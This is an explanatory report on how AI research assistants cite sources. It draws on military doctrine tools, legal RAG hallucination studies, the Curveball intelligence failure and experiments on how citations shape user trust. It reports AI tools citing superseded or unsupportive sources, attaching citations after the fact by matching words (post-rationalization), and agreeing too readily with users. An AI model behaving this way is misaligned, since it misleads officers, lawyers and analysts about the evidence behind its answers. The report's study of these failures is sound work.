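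The system needs to record each manual's status instead. It could read the notice on the cover of each new manual and mark the edition named there as superseded. This rule would need exceptions because the Army sometimes replaces only part of a manual. The 2022 FM 5-0, for example, replaced some chapters of FM 6-0. One revision can also lead to another. After the March 2025 changes to FM 3-0, the Army cut the special operations imperatives in FM 3-05 from 12 to five, which now supplement the general list. An assistant with the latest FM 3-0 but an outdated FM 3-05 could still give a special operations planner seven imperatives too many.

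Historians and students need old editions, so deleting them all would cause other problems. The Army War College's digital library holds the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2008), so a manual in an official collection is not necessarily current. Deleting old manuals would also leave quotations from them in other documents. A lesson written in 2023 could accurately quote the 2022 imperatives and would stay in the collection after somebody removed the manual. VICTOR's databases include course material and after-action reviews, so such quotations could affect its answers even if its manuals are up to date.

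The problem may grow as the Army updates its doctrine more quickly. The 2022 edition of FM 3-0 lasted 29 months, about half as long as the 2017 edition, and Small Wars Journal calls the 2025 revision uncharacteristically rapid. The Army wants soldiers' experience with drones to lead to faster changes in doctrine, and McMahan hopes AI will help new doctrine reach soldiers sooner. Soldiers would benefit from more current manuals, but whoever maintains an assistant's document collection would have to update it more often.

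### Errors that nobody caught

The directorate's reports include only errors that somebody caught, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Stenson describes one outdated test question but doesn't say how many questions the tools produced or how many other outdated ones got through. A single reported case is consistent with experts catching nine in ten such errors or only one in ten. Researchers have measured error rates for legal research tools by checking samples of their answers, which the directorate's accounts don't do.

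Invented sources may also seem more common than they are because they are easier to notice. Suppose a tool cites 10 invented articles and 30 outdated manuals in a month. If the writers catch nine of the invented articles but only three of the outdated manuals, they will see three times as many invented articles as outdated manuals, even though the tool cited three times as many outdated manuals. McMahan's remark is good evidence of what doctrine writers notice but weak evidence of which errors the tools make most often.

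Doctrine writers probably catch more errors than a typical staff officer would, because they work with manuals every day and checking is part of their job. They may also ask harder questions, which could produce more errors.

The directorate's accounts don't measure how military personnel respond to citations, because they don't compare users who saw a citation with users who didn't, or count how many opened a source or adopted an answer. The expert's subject knowledge exposed an outdated source, but that doesn't show whether a reference to an Army manual makes other users less careful. Nearly all the experiments on how citations affect trust have used civilians. A test closer to military use would give staff officers the same answer with a citation to a current manual, a citation to a superseded one or no citation, and record whether they checked the edition before putting the answer into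 a plan.

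## Legal research tools: how often citations to an authoritative collection fail

No error rate for a doctrine assistant appears to be public, so the closest measured comparison comes from law. Lawyers also work from a ranked body of official texts in which newer documents replace older ones, and several companies sell them assistants that answer questions from those texts and link to the sources.

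Companies that sell legal research tools have made promises much like the Pentagon's for GenAI.mil. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Its competitor LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) quote both claims and test the two companies' products in *Hallucination-Free?*.

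### Three products and 202 questions

Two of the products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search large collections of court decisions and statutes. The third, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guidance articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without any search.

The 202 questions included 80 on general legal research and 70 on law that varies by place or has changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not select questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. They ran the test between March and May 2024.

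Graders with legal expertise judged whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether the cited sources supported it. They called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it misinterpreted its source or cited one that did not apply. For example, an assistant could correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. Another grader regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them.

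| Product | Accurate, with valid sources | Incomplete (refused, or gave no source) | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so searching a legal collection helped. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. Even with a small, carefully edited collection, it produced almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones.

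The last column combines wrong answers with correct answers that cite the wrong source, so it is not a rate of citation failure. LexisNexis also disputed the result. In a statement that Legal Dive published, the company said that its own data suggested a much lower rate and that "linked" meant a user could review the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer would be free of hallucinations.

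The questions were also deliberately hard, and the researchers do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. A doctrine assistant that mostly answers questions about forms and definitions could do much better.

The researchers recorded what contributed to each hallucination. One of their categories, "inapplicable authority", is closer to the doctrine problem than others. It covers sources from the wrong court or jurisdiction, sources about the wrong statute, and overruled cases. This category contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Multiplying these shares by each product's hallucination rate gives roughly 6 to 8 of every 100 questions. The rate for outdated sources alone would be lower, because overruled cases are only part of the category.

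The study's results somewhat ease Scharre's worry that language models agree too readily with their users. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false premises, and agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations. However, the evidence is thin because only 22 questions contained false premises, and Lexis+ AI once credited a real case to a judge who never existed. A false statement of law is also easier to contradict than an officer's preference for one plan over another.

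### A current case cited for an overturned rule

In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated that when a driver cannot show any identification, police may make a limited search of places in the vehicle where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described *Arturo D.*, a California case in which the court upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* The answer therefore presented an abandoned rule as current law.

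*Lopez* exists, is on the right subject and is the more recent authority. The only problem with the citation is that the case does not support the claim. A lawyer who opened the link and searched for "Arturo D." would find the name, but might stop reading at a summary of the old rule, before the part where the court rejects it.

The software could have made the same mistake. A court usually describes a rule before overturning it, and a system that splits a decision into passages may separate the description from the rejection. The passage describing the old rule could then be the closest match to the question. Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether this happened, because the products list the documents they retrieved but not the exact text the model received.

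A doctrine assistant could make this error even when it retrieves a current manual. Suppose a new field manual explains that headquarters used to follow one procedure and should now follow another. An assistant that retrieved only the first half of the explanation could recommend the old procedure and cite the new manual. An officer who checked the edition would find it in force and might stop checking.

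In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing anything. Westlaw puts a red flag on any case that is no longer good law on at least one point, and the researchers did not see the tool cite a flagged case in the answers they graded. They suspect that the tool writes the statement first and adds citations in a second pass that leaves out flagged cases. The reader then sees the outdated rule without the citation that would have shown it was outdated.

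Developers of a doctrine assistant could easily repeat this mistake by forbidding citations to superseded manuals while still letting the model read them.

### What tests since 2024 have found

LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the Stanford researchers finished testing the first. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading their study with caution.

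Newer results for other products are better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three specialized legal assistants, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 research questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal assistants scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. Graders could give partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were entirely correct. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower overall than any of the four products, partly because their shorter answers omitted details the graders were looking for.

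Vals AI graded the cited sources separately, and the legal assistants scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on average in that grading. ChatGPT did better on sources in only one category, questions that required the most up-to-date information, because it could search the web. VICTOR's designers exclude the open internet, so they may face the same trade-off.

The Vals AI report has three weaknesses as a follow-up to the Stanford test. Vals AI acknowledges that some of the companies it tested are its customers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published scores may favor products that did well.

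Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw and LexisNexis again in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, using features that compare the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp overpayments from a person's benefits. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. For Alaska, it wrongly answered that the state could make the deduction and cited unrelated sections of law, which are irrelevant citations in the sense used here. Lexis+ AI erred the other way, missing 71% of the laws it should have found.

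These results probably understate how well the commercial tools did. The answer key came from an official Labor Department compilation, and the department's attorneys had missed some state laws. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only when grading their own tool, STARA, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. The omissions also show that an answer can match an official publication and still be wrong.

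STARA's better performance suggests that its method could also help with doctrine. STARA tracks where each provision sits in a legal code and adds the definitions and cross-references the provision depends on. A doctrine assistant could similarly attach a manual's definitions and exceptions to each passage. But STARA's developers also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

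### Support rates in general research tools

Audits of general research tools come closer to measuring citation support directly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two tests of research agents, AI systems that search many sources and write a long report. The first, DRBench, used 100 doctoral-level research tasks and checked whether each cited web page supported the claim it was cited for. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The second, DRACO, used 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025), which audited both search assistants and research agents, found citation accuracy of 40–80%.

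The results differ partly because the tests used different questions and grading rules. They should not be compared directly with the Stanford figures, which count answers. If 94% of citations support their claims and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 citations in a report do so is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. A staff officer with such a report should therefore expect at least one bad citation, even though the system's accuracy sounds high.

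### A correct citation attached afterwards

All these tests check whether a source supports a claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) test faithfulness, meaning whether the source also shaped the answer.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. If the model already had the answer and then looked for a retrieved document containing the same words, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one. They call this post-rationalization. It can also produce a bad citation, such as a document about Berlin's nightlife chosen because it contains the word "Berlin".

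They tested for this with Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained specifically for RAG. After the model answered a question with citations, they took a short phrase from a statement in the answer, typically two to four words or word fragments, and added it to a document that had not supported the statement. Then they asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document, it had probably matched words rather than used the evidence. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before.

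The 57% figure is the share of cases in which a deliberate trap worked, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model and added a control. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still among its five passages.

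On the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, the smaller model cited the passages with the added words for those claims in 52 of 371 cases, or 14%. Without the added words, it never cited the same passages for those claims. On three other question sets, the rates with the added words were 3%, 9% and 15%. The two studies used different models and counted the results differently, so the drop from 57% to 14% doesn't show that models have improved.

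Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original, though the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points. If a vendor shows that its tool's answers have become more accurate, that is therefore weak evidence that the tool's citations have become more faithful.

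The trap shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but not where the answer came from. The model may have used the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong label. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require looking inside the model. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one small model and found that its decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

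Matching words would be a particularly poor guide in doctrine because successive editions of a manual share so much wording. A model trained on the 2022 edition could easily reproduce its imperative on making initial contact but cite the March 2025 edition.

### How far the comparison with doctrine goes

Law and doctrine both rank their sources, and the legal tools sometimes got the ranking wrong. One answer from Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. An assistant that let an Army techniques publication override a field manual would make the same kind of error.

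Doctrine should be easier to handle than case law in some ways. A court decision contains both sides' arguments, and Westlaw's tool once attributed a defendant's position to the court. This was a reasoning error, a category that contributed to 61% of the tool's hallucinations. A field manual mostly contains one institution's position, and a new edition usually replaces the old one entirely. VICTOR's posts and after-action reviews are messier because they contain disagreements and second-hand claims, and they may have no equivalent of Westlaw's red flag.

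Lawyers, like Marines using GenAI.mil, remain responsible for what they produce with an AI assistant. Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either check every claim and citation, which uses up much of the time saved, or accept risks they can't measure. The study graded the tools' answers but didn't observe lawyers at work, so it doesn't show how many of the errors they would have caught.

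In litigation, though, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for bad citations, and a judge can punish the lawyer who filed them. Afane and colleagues note that AI tools, mostly consumer chatbots rather than specialized legal products, have invented citations or statutes in more than 400 court cases worldwide. Specialized tools don't remove the problem. LLRX reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

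A military staff has reviewers too, but they are likely to focus on whether the plan will work. A subordinate battalion may object that it has too little time without asking which doctrine paragraph the brigade relied on. An enemy who benefits from a bad plan has no reason to point out the faulty citation behind it. If the operation goes badly, the staff may blame the weather, the terrain or a broken radio, and the same citation could appear in the next order.

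## Intelligence reports: what a source reference must carry, and the Curveball case

The Army makes a rule official by publishing it, so an officer can prove a claim about doctrine by finding the cited rule in a manual that is in force. An intelligence report can't prove a claim that way, because what a person said or a sensor picked up may be false even if the report records it accurately.

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and an officer asks an assistant whether a bridge will carry tanks. The assistant answers that it will and cites a report by number. In the report, a local truck driver tells an interviewer that he saw tanks cross the bridge in March. The report is real and relevant, but it shows only that a driver said he saw this. The officer still doesn't know whether the driver was there, whether he had a reason to lie, or whether a flood has damaged the bridge since.

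Intelligence reports also go out of date differently from manuals. The Army announces when it replaces a manual, but a report about a bridge goes out of date when the bridge changes, even if nobody writes a new one. A filter that removes superseded documents would therefore leave the driver's report in place.

### What an endnote must contain

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for citing such reports in Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The Federation of American Scientists lists the directive as dating from January 2015. One stated aim is "to enhance the credibility and transparency of intelligence analysis", so ODNI expects citations to make readers trust an analysis more. Another is to help readers judge the quality of the sources.

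An analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote has up to nine elements: three classification markings, the originator, an identifier for finding the document, its title, its date, a page number if there is one, and a source descriptor.

A source descriptor is a short account of what makes one source more or less believable. It can cover how the source got the information, whether anyone has validated the source, possible bias or deception, and whether the information is still current. For the bridge, it might read "a driver who uses the road weekly, reporting for the first time on what he saw in March". ODNI prefers analysts to put the descriptor in the main text, where readers will see it without turning to the endnotes.

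Analysts should also cite the most original usable source, so someone who read about the bridge in a later summary should cite the driver's report instead. Background reading goes in a separate list, with a reason for each entry. A general article about military bridges could appear there, but not in an endnote to the claim about tanks.

A source summary statement assesses the sources together. It covers their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the main judgments, and which really corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI "strongly encourages" these statements but doesn't require them.

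The directive covers only types of product that an agency has designated, and only after the agency has reviewed or validated a product and sent it to outside readers. It would normally not cover a chatbot's answer on an analyst's own screen. In crises and urgent military operations, an agency can send out an analysis first and supply the full sourcing up to 30 days later, so a brigade with 24 hours to plan might get the sourcing weeks after the crossing.

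### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates two kinds of uncertainty that people often confuse. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and analysts must express it in terms with fixed ranges, such as "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%). Confidence is how good the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources.

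Likelihood and confidence can differ widely. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A careful answer about the bridge would therefore use two sentences: "The bridge will probably carry tanks. Our confidence is low because we have only one driver's account, from March."

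Analysts must also distinguish what a source reported from what they assume or conclude. If an assistant uses a driver's account to answer "the bridge will carry tanks" and adds a document number, it has turned that account into a conclusion without telling the officer.

| What the officer needs to know | Where an analyst would put it | Does a bare document number show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which document to open | Identifier in the endnote | Yes |
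| Who issued it, and when | Endnote | Only if the number happens to include them |
| How the source knew, and why the source might be wrong | Source descriptor | No |
| Whether several reports come from different sources | Source summary statement | No |
| How likely the claim is | A probability term in the text | No |
| How good the basis for the claim is | A confidence statement in the text | No |

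A source link is better than a number because an officer with the time and clearance to read the report can open it and may find a description of the source. When an agency prepares a less secret version of an analysis, ODNI allows it to reduce the endnote to the identifier alone. A staff without access to the most secret systems may therefore receive the least informative kind of citation.

### Curveball: many reports, one man

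In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told policymakers, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had fabricated his claim that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile laboratories.

Germany's intelligence service controlled Curveball and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The article described the findings of a commission that investigated the prewar intelligence. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out 95 reports from him, by the agency's own later count.

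Analysts were careful at first, attributing the claim in a December 2000 paper to "a single source" and adding that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In an October 2001 paper, also based on Curveball, analysts wrote that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which they wrote jointly, the agencies attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources".

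There were indeed several sources, but they had contributed very unequally.

| Source on mobile laboratories | Reports | What became of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | 95 | The CIA concluded in 2004 that he had fabricated it |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took it back in October 2003 |
| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
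| A fourth source | 1 | The CIA later found that he was not its direct source |

Curveball supplied 95 of these 98 reports. A footnote for every report would have given a reader 98 genuine document numbers that traced back to four people, none of whom turned out to provide reliable first-hand evidence.

An assistant searching these reports would probably have cited Curveball several times. If it picked five of the 98 at random, the chance that all five were his would be (93 × 92 × 91) / (98 × 97 × 96), or about 85%. Real searches aren't random, but reports by one man about one subject tend to use the same words, so they would often appear together near the top of the results. The officer would see five document numbers after the claim. Ding and colleagues tested on civilians whether more citations lead to more trust.

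How much those five reports should change a reader's mind depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts out 20% confident that the laboratories exist (odds of 1 to 4) and that each report from a new source doubles the odds. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If one man is behind all five and is either honest throughout or lying throughout, the odds double only once, to 1 to 2, or about 33%. The same five citations could therefore justify a judgment of "very likely" or "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

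In practice, later reports from the same person are worth a little more than that, because they give investigators more details to check. One such detail eventually helped expose Curveball.

### The warnings were not in the reports

Opening the cited reports would not have revealed the problem. They seem to have recorded what Curveball said, and he said a great deal about mobile laboratories. The reasons to doubt him were elsewhere:

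- In May 2000 a Defense Department officer working with the CIA met him and thought he had a hangover. Curveball also spoke excellent English, although his handlers had told the Americans that he spoke none.
- By early 2001 the handlers were describing him as "out of control" and could not find him.
- In 2001 two foreign services noted that overhead images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories used.
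- In April 2002 another foreign service was inclined to believe much of his reporting but said that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.
- In the autumn of 2002, by a CIA division chief's account, a representative of the handling service told him that Curveball might be a fabricator.

The CIA's weapons analysts knew about several of these warnings and still believed him, partly because his descriptions were detailed, American contractors had confirmed that the design he described would work, and his story fitted what the agencies already expected of Iraq. But a workable design doesn't show that anyone built it. Some of the details that analysts could confirm were in published literature or concerned places that may not have been secret.

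The analysts explained away the solid, six-foot-high wall as a temporary structure that Iraq might have put up to deceive them. When the CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was out of Iraq during a 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed.

People further from the reports assumed the case rested on more evidence than it did. The division chief didn't think his warning was especially important, because he assumed there must be other evidence. Senior officials disagree about which warnings reached them. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations Security Council. He had not heard about the serious doubts about Curveball.

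A source descriptor does not necessarily help readers judge a source. The 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant that his claims were technically plausible, but a reader would naturally think that they had found him trustworthy. Under the current Directive 206, analysts take the descriptor of an intelligence source from the source document, so it can be no more reliable than the vetting behind it. The DIA's human intelligence service regarded itself as a "conduit" for Curveball's information and did not try to establish whether he was truthful.

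A good source summary statement, which remains optional under the directive, would have been more useful because it would have had to explain that nearly all the reports came from one man whom no American agency could question.

The simplest improvement to an assistant would be to group citations by source. An agency could give each source a code that hides the person's identity, and the assistant could then display "five reports, one source" beside the claim. This would have exposed the reliance on Curveball, but it would not detect two people repeating the same rumor, since they would have different codes.

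### A fabricator who stayed in the files

The agencies had identified the defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress as a fabricator five months before the estimate. The DIA sent a notice about him but didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed and recognize which report it applied to. They began using his information again in July 2002.

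The estimate didn't cite the DIA's report for his claim. It cited a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. A reader who checked the citation would have found the claim in a published article and might have counted it as independent confirmation. If analysts in 2002 had followed a rule to cite the most original source, they would have gone to the DIA's report, but they would still have needed the separate notice to learn that its source was a fabricator.

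A search tool could make the same mistake, because a question about mobile laboratories would match the wording of the original report much better than a short notice about the source's honesty. The system would need to attach the notice to every passage from that report, much as Westlaw puts a red flag on an overruled case. It would also need to find later papers that repeated the claim. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished analyses had relied on which sources.

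In some cases, though, opening the source is enough to reveal obvious errors, which an officer who never opens citations will miss. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency examined documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq and immediately recognized them as forgeries. The documents had misspelled words and forged signatures, cited an out-of-date law, and mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The US Embassy in Rome had received them the previous October, but the CIA did not check their authenticity for months.

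### Osiris, the CIA's open-source assistant

Osiris is the CIA's language-model tool for analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies. It writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot for follow-up questions. Thousands of analysts were using it by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told the magazine that month that it was the only such system the agency had disclosed publicly.

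Osiris works from unclassified material that is publicly or commercially available, so it does not cite secret reports like Curveball's. But open sources can still share a single origin, as when dozens of websites repeat one news agency's story, so counting links can mislead Osiris users too.

The CIA described citations as part of its chatbot from the beginning. Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* reported in 2023 that the tool would provide summaries of open-source material with citations. Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's Open-Source Enterprise, said that analysts could see the original data source and that the chatbot's answers would be "also sourced", according to ExecutiveGov. A commentator in SiliconANGLE (2023) praised the design for letting the tool "show or prove the responses it generates". A link to the original can show where a response came from, but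 it proves very little if the original is a false news report.

Little public information exists about what Osiris citations display. ExecutiveGov noted that the CIA had not disclosed further details, and later descriptions are too brief to show whether a citation includes a date, a source descriptor, or a warning that several articles have the same origin. Without that information, nobody outside the agencies can compare the citations with the endnotes that Directive 206 requires, let alone estimate how often the citations support the answers.

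Access to the original is especially important in Osiris because software may already have processed the material. Ewbank (2024) describes the open-source intelligence that Osiris summarizes as the result of AI-powered workflows, though experts guide the system and curate its data. The CIA also uses AI to translate and transcribe material. If a machine translation turns "the bridge is closed" into "the bridge is open", the chatbot can still summarize and cite the translation accurately. An analyst who opens only the translation will find that it matches the answer.

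According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, in intelligence agencies' reports and analysis. The standard should help readers of a finished report, but it doesn't settle what an analyst sees in the chatbot while writing one.

Assistants may next start citing reports that other AI systems wrote. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) reported that the CIA had produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, and that its deputy director expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. If an assistant cited both a human-written report and an AI-written summary of it, an officer would see two documents from a single source.

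## Ding and colleagues: trust in answers with valid, random and no citations

An officer may trust an answer more because a document number follows it, even if the number is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. Ding and colleagues tested this effect on members of the public on 13 March 2024. The researchers came from the University of Notre Dame and the consulting firm Deloitte, with funding from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and the survey did not ask about military experience.

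### What the participants saw

Each participant typed ten questions into a plain web form that invited them to ask anything. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the site cut to three sentences. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10. They earned two dollars, and the median participant took 17 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations (108 people), one citation (96) or five (101). These groups add up to 305 rather than 303, and the paper does not explain the difference. The citations were bare numerals after the answer, and hovering over one displayed a web address.

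Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 saw "valid" ones and 87 saw random ones. The valid citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and nobody checked whether those pages supported it. The random citations were links the site had found for other people's questions, so someone who asked how far away the Moon is could get the right distance with a link to a page about houseplants.

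Most of the random links were probably irrelevant citations. Li and Aral, in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), tested invalid links on a larger, national sample.

### One citation raised trust about as much as five

| Citations shown | Average trust (1–10) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Participants rated answers with citations 0.41 points higher on average than answers without them, a small effect of about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation. They already trusted the uncited answers a good deal, so their ratings had little room to rise.

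Cited answers also took slightly longer to appear, because the site had to search for sources. Some participants may have taken the pause as a sign that the chatbot was looking something up, so the citations may not account for the whole increase in trust.

The difference between one citation and five was 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues had expected five to do better, and they suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough to satisfy people. Another possible explanation is that each participant saw only one format, so those who always saw five citations may not have thought of five as a lot.

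The number of citations may matter more when people compare two answers side by side, but the evidence is mixed. Users of *Search Arena* (2025) tended to prefer answers with more citations, while *SciArena* (2025) found only a slight preference for answers with more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations. These studies measured which answer people preferred rather than how much they said they trusted it.

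If the result carries over to intelligence reports, an officer who sees five Curveball reports cited after a claim would trust the claim little more than an officer who sees one. One unreliable report would be enough to raise trust. But the numerals in the experiment didn't name any sources, and analysts learn to look for corroboration, so five separate report numbers might well raise their trust more than one would.

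### How much of the increase survives with random citations

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues say that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Their main evidence is a regression, which estimates how much each feature of an answer adds to its rating. Leaving out the adjustments for age, education and other personal characteristics, it is:

trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random)

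Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. A valid citation therefore adds 0.394 points, and a random one adds 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points, about a third as much.

Both coefficients are statistically significant, but their sum may not be. To support the claim in the abstract, the researchers would need to compare all answers with random citations to all answers with none, and they report no such test. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a 95% confidence interval for this difference of about −0.08 to +0.34, which is compatible with random citations having no effect.

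The closest comparison Ding and colleagues report covers only random citations that participants checked. Trust in answers with those citations averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). They conclude that people trusted these answers no more than uncited ones. But this comparison can't show how random citations affect people who don't check them, and participants who checked may have already doubted the answer.

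The conference version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), makes the same claim in its abstract and reports the same results, but still doesn't include the missing test. It also leaves out the supplementary tables, so readers see the two coefficients only as points on a chart and can't subtract them exactly. It does link to the public data.

Those data could also resolve a discrepancy in the figures. Since 44% of the people with citations saw random ones, the coefficients imply that cited answers should score about 0.28 points higher than uncited ones (0.394 − 0.44 × 0.268), but the actual difference was 0.41. The adjustments for personal characteristics may explain some of this. The dataset may also label about half of the uncited answers as "random", which would make the figures fit almost exactly. In that case, 0.126 would not be the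 difference between random citations and none. Averaging the ratings separately for valid, random and no citations would settle this.

### Valid and random citations looked the same

Participants had to move the mouse over a citation to tell whether it was valid or random. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%).

This makes the 0.268-point penalty for random citations hard to explain. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55. Even if every checked answer with a valid citation had received a perfect 10, the difference would be 2.45 points for about a tenth of the answers, which would lower the overall average by only 0.24 points. Random citations could have had a larger effect if people who found one also trusted later answers less, but Ding and colleagues found no sign of that.

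Much of the penalty may therefore be due to chance. The 87 people with random citations may tend to give lower ratings than the 110 with valid ones, or may have asked questions that ChatGPT answered less convincingly.

If so, the estimate that random citations keep a third of the effect is probably too low when nobody checks the citations. A reader who sees only a citation number can't tell whether the source is relevant, so good and bad citations would both raise trust by the full 0.4 points or so. For bad citations, that entire increase would be unwarranted.

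A military assistant may show more than a numeral. Without opening the source, an officer can recognize "FM 5-0" as a manual on planning and would probably notice if the assistant cited a manual on vehicle repair instead. But the 2010 and 2022 editions of FM 5-0 have the same number, so a superseded source could be as hard to spot as a random link was in this experiment. The name of an official manual might also raise trust by more than 0.4 points, but the experiment did not test this.

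### Who checked, and what happened afterwards

Participants checked few answers, but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once. Of those shown one citation, 24 of 96 (25%) checked at least once, compared with 59 of 101 (58%) of those shown five.

Extra citations may have made participants more curious, but they also added numerals that participants could hover over by accident, and the site counted every hover as a check. Even a deliberate check displayed only the source's address, not the page. The 9.77% figure is therefore not the share of answers for which somebody read a source. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) found that prominent sources drew many more hovers, while clicks remained infrequent.

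Participants checked citations about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning, and about as often for one type of question as for another. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often, though the researchers warn against reading much into this because the sample was small.

Ding and colleagues expected people who found a random citation to trust the chatbot less afterwards. They compared each person's trust ratings for the three questions before a check with those for the three after it, and found no significant drop. People may have treated the bad link as a single mistake, or they may not have recognized it as bad, since a web address doesn't always show what a page is about.

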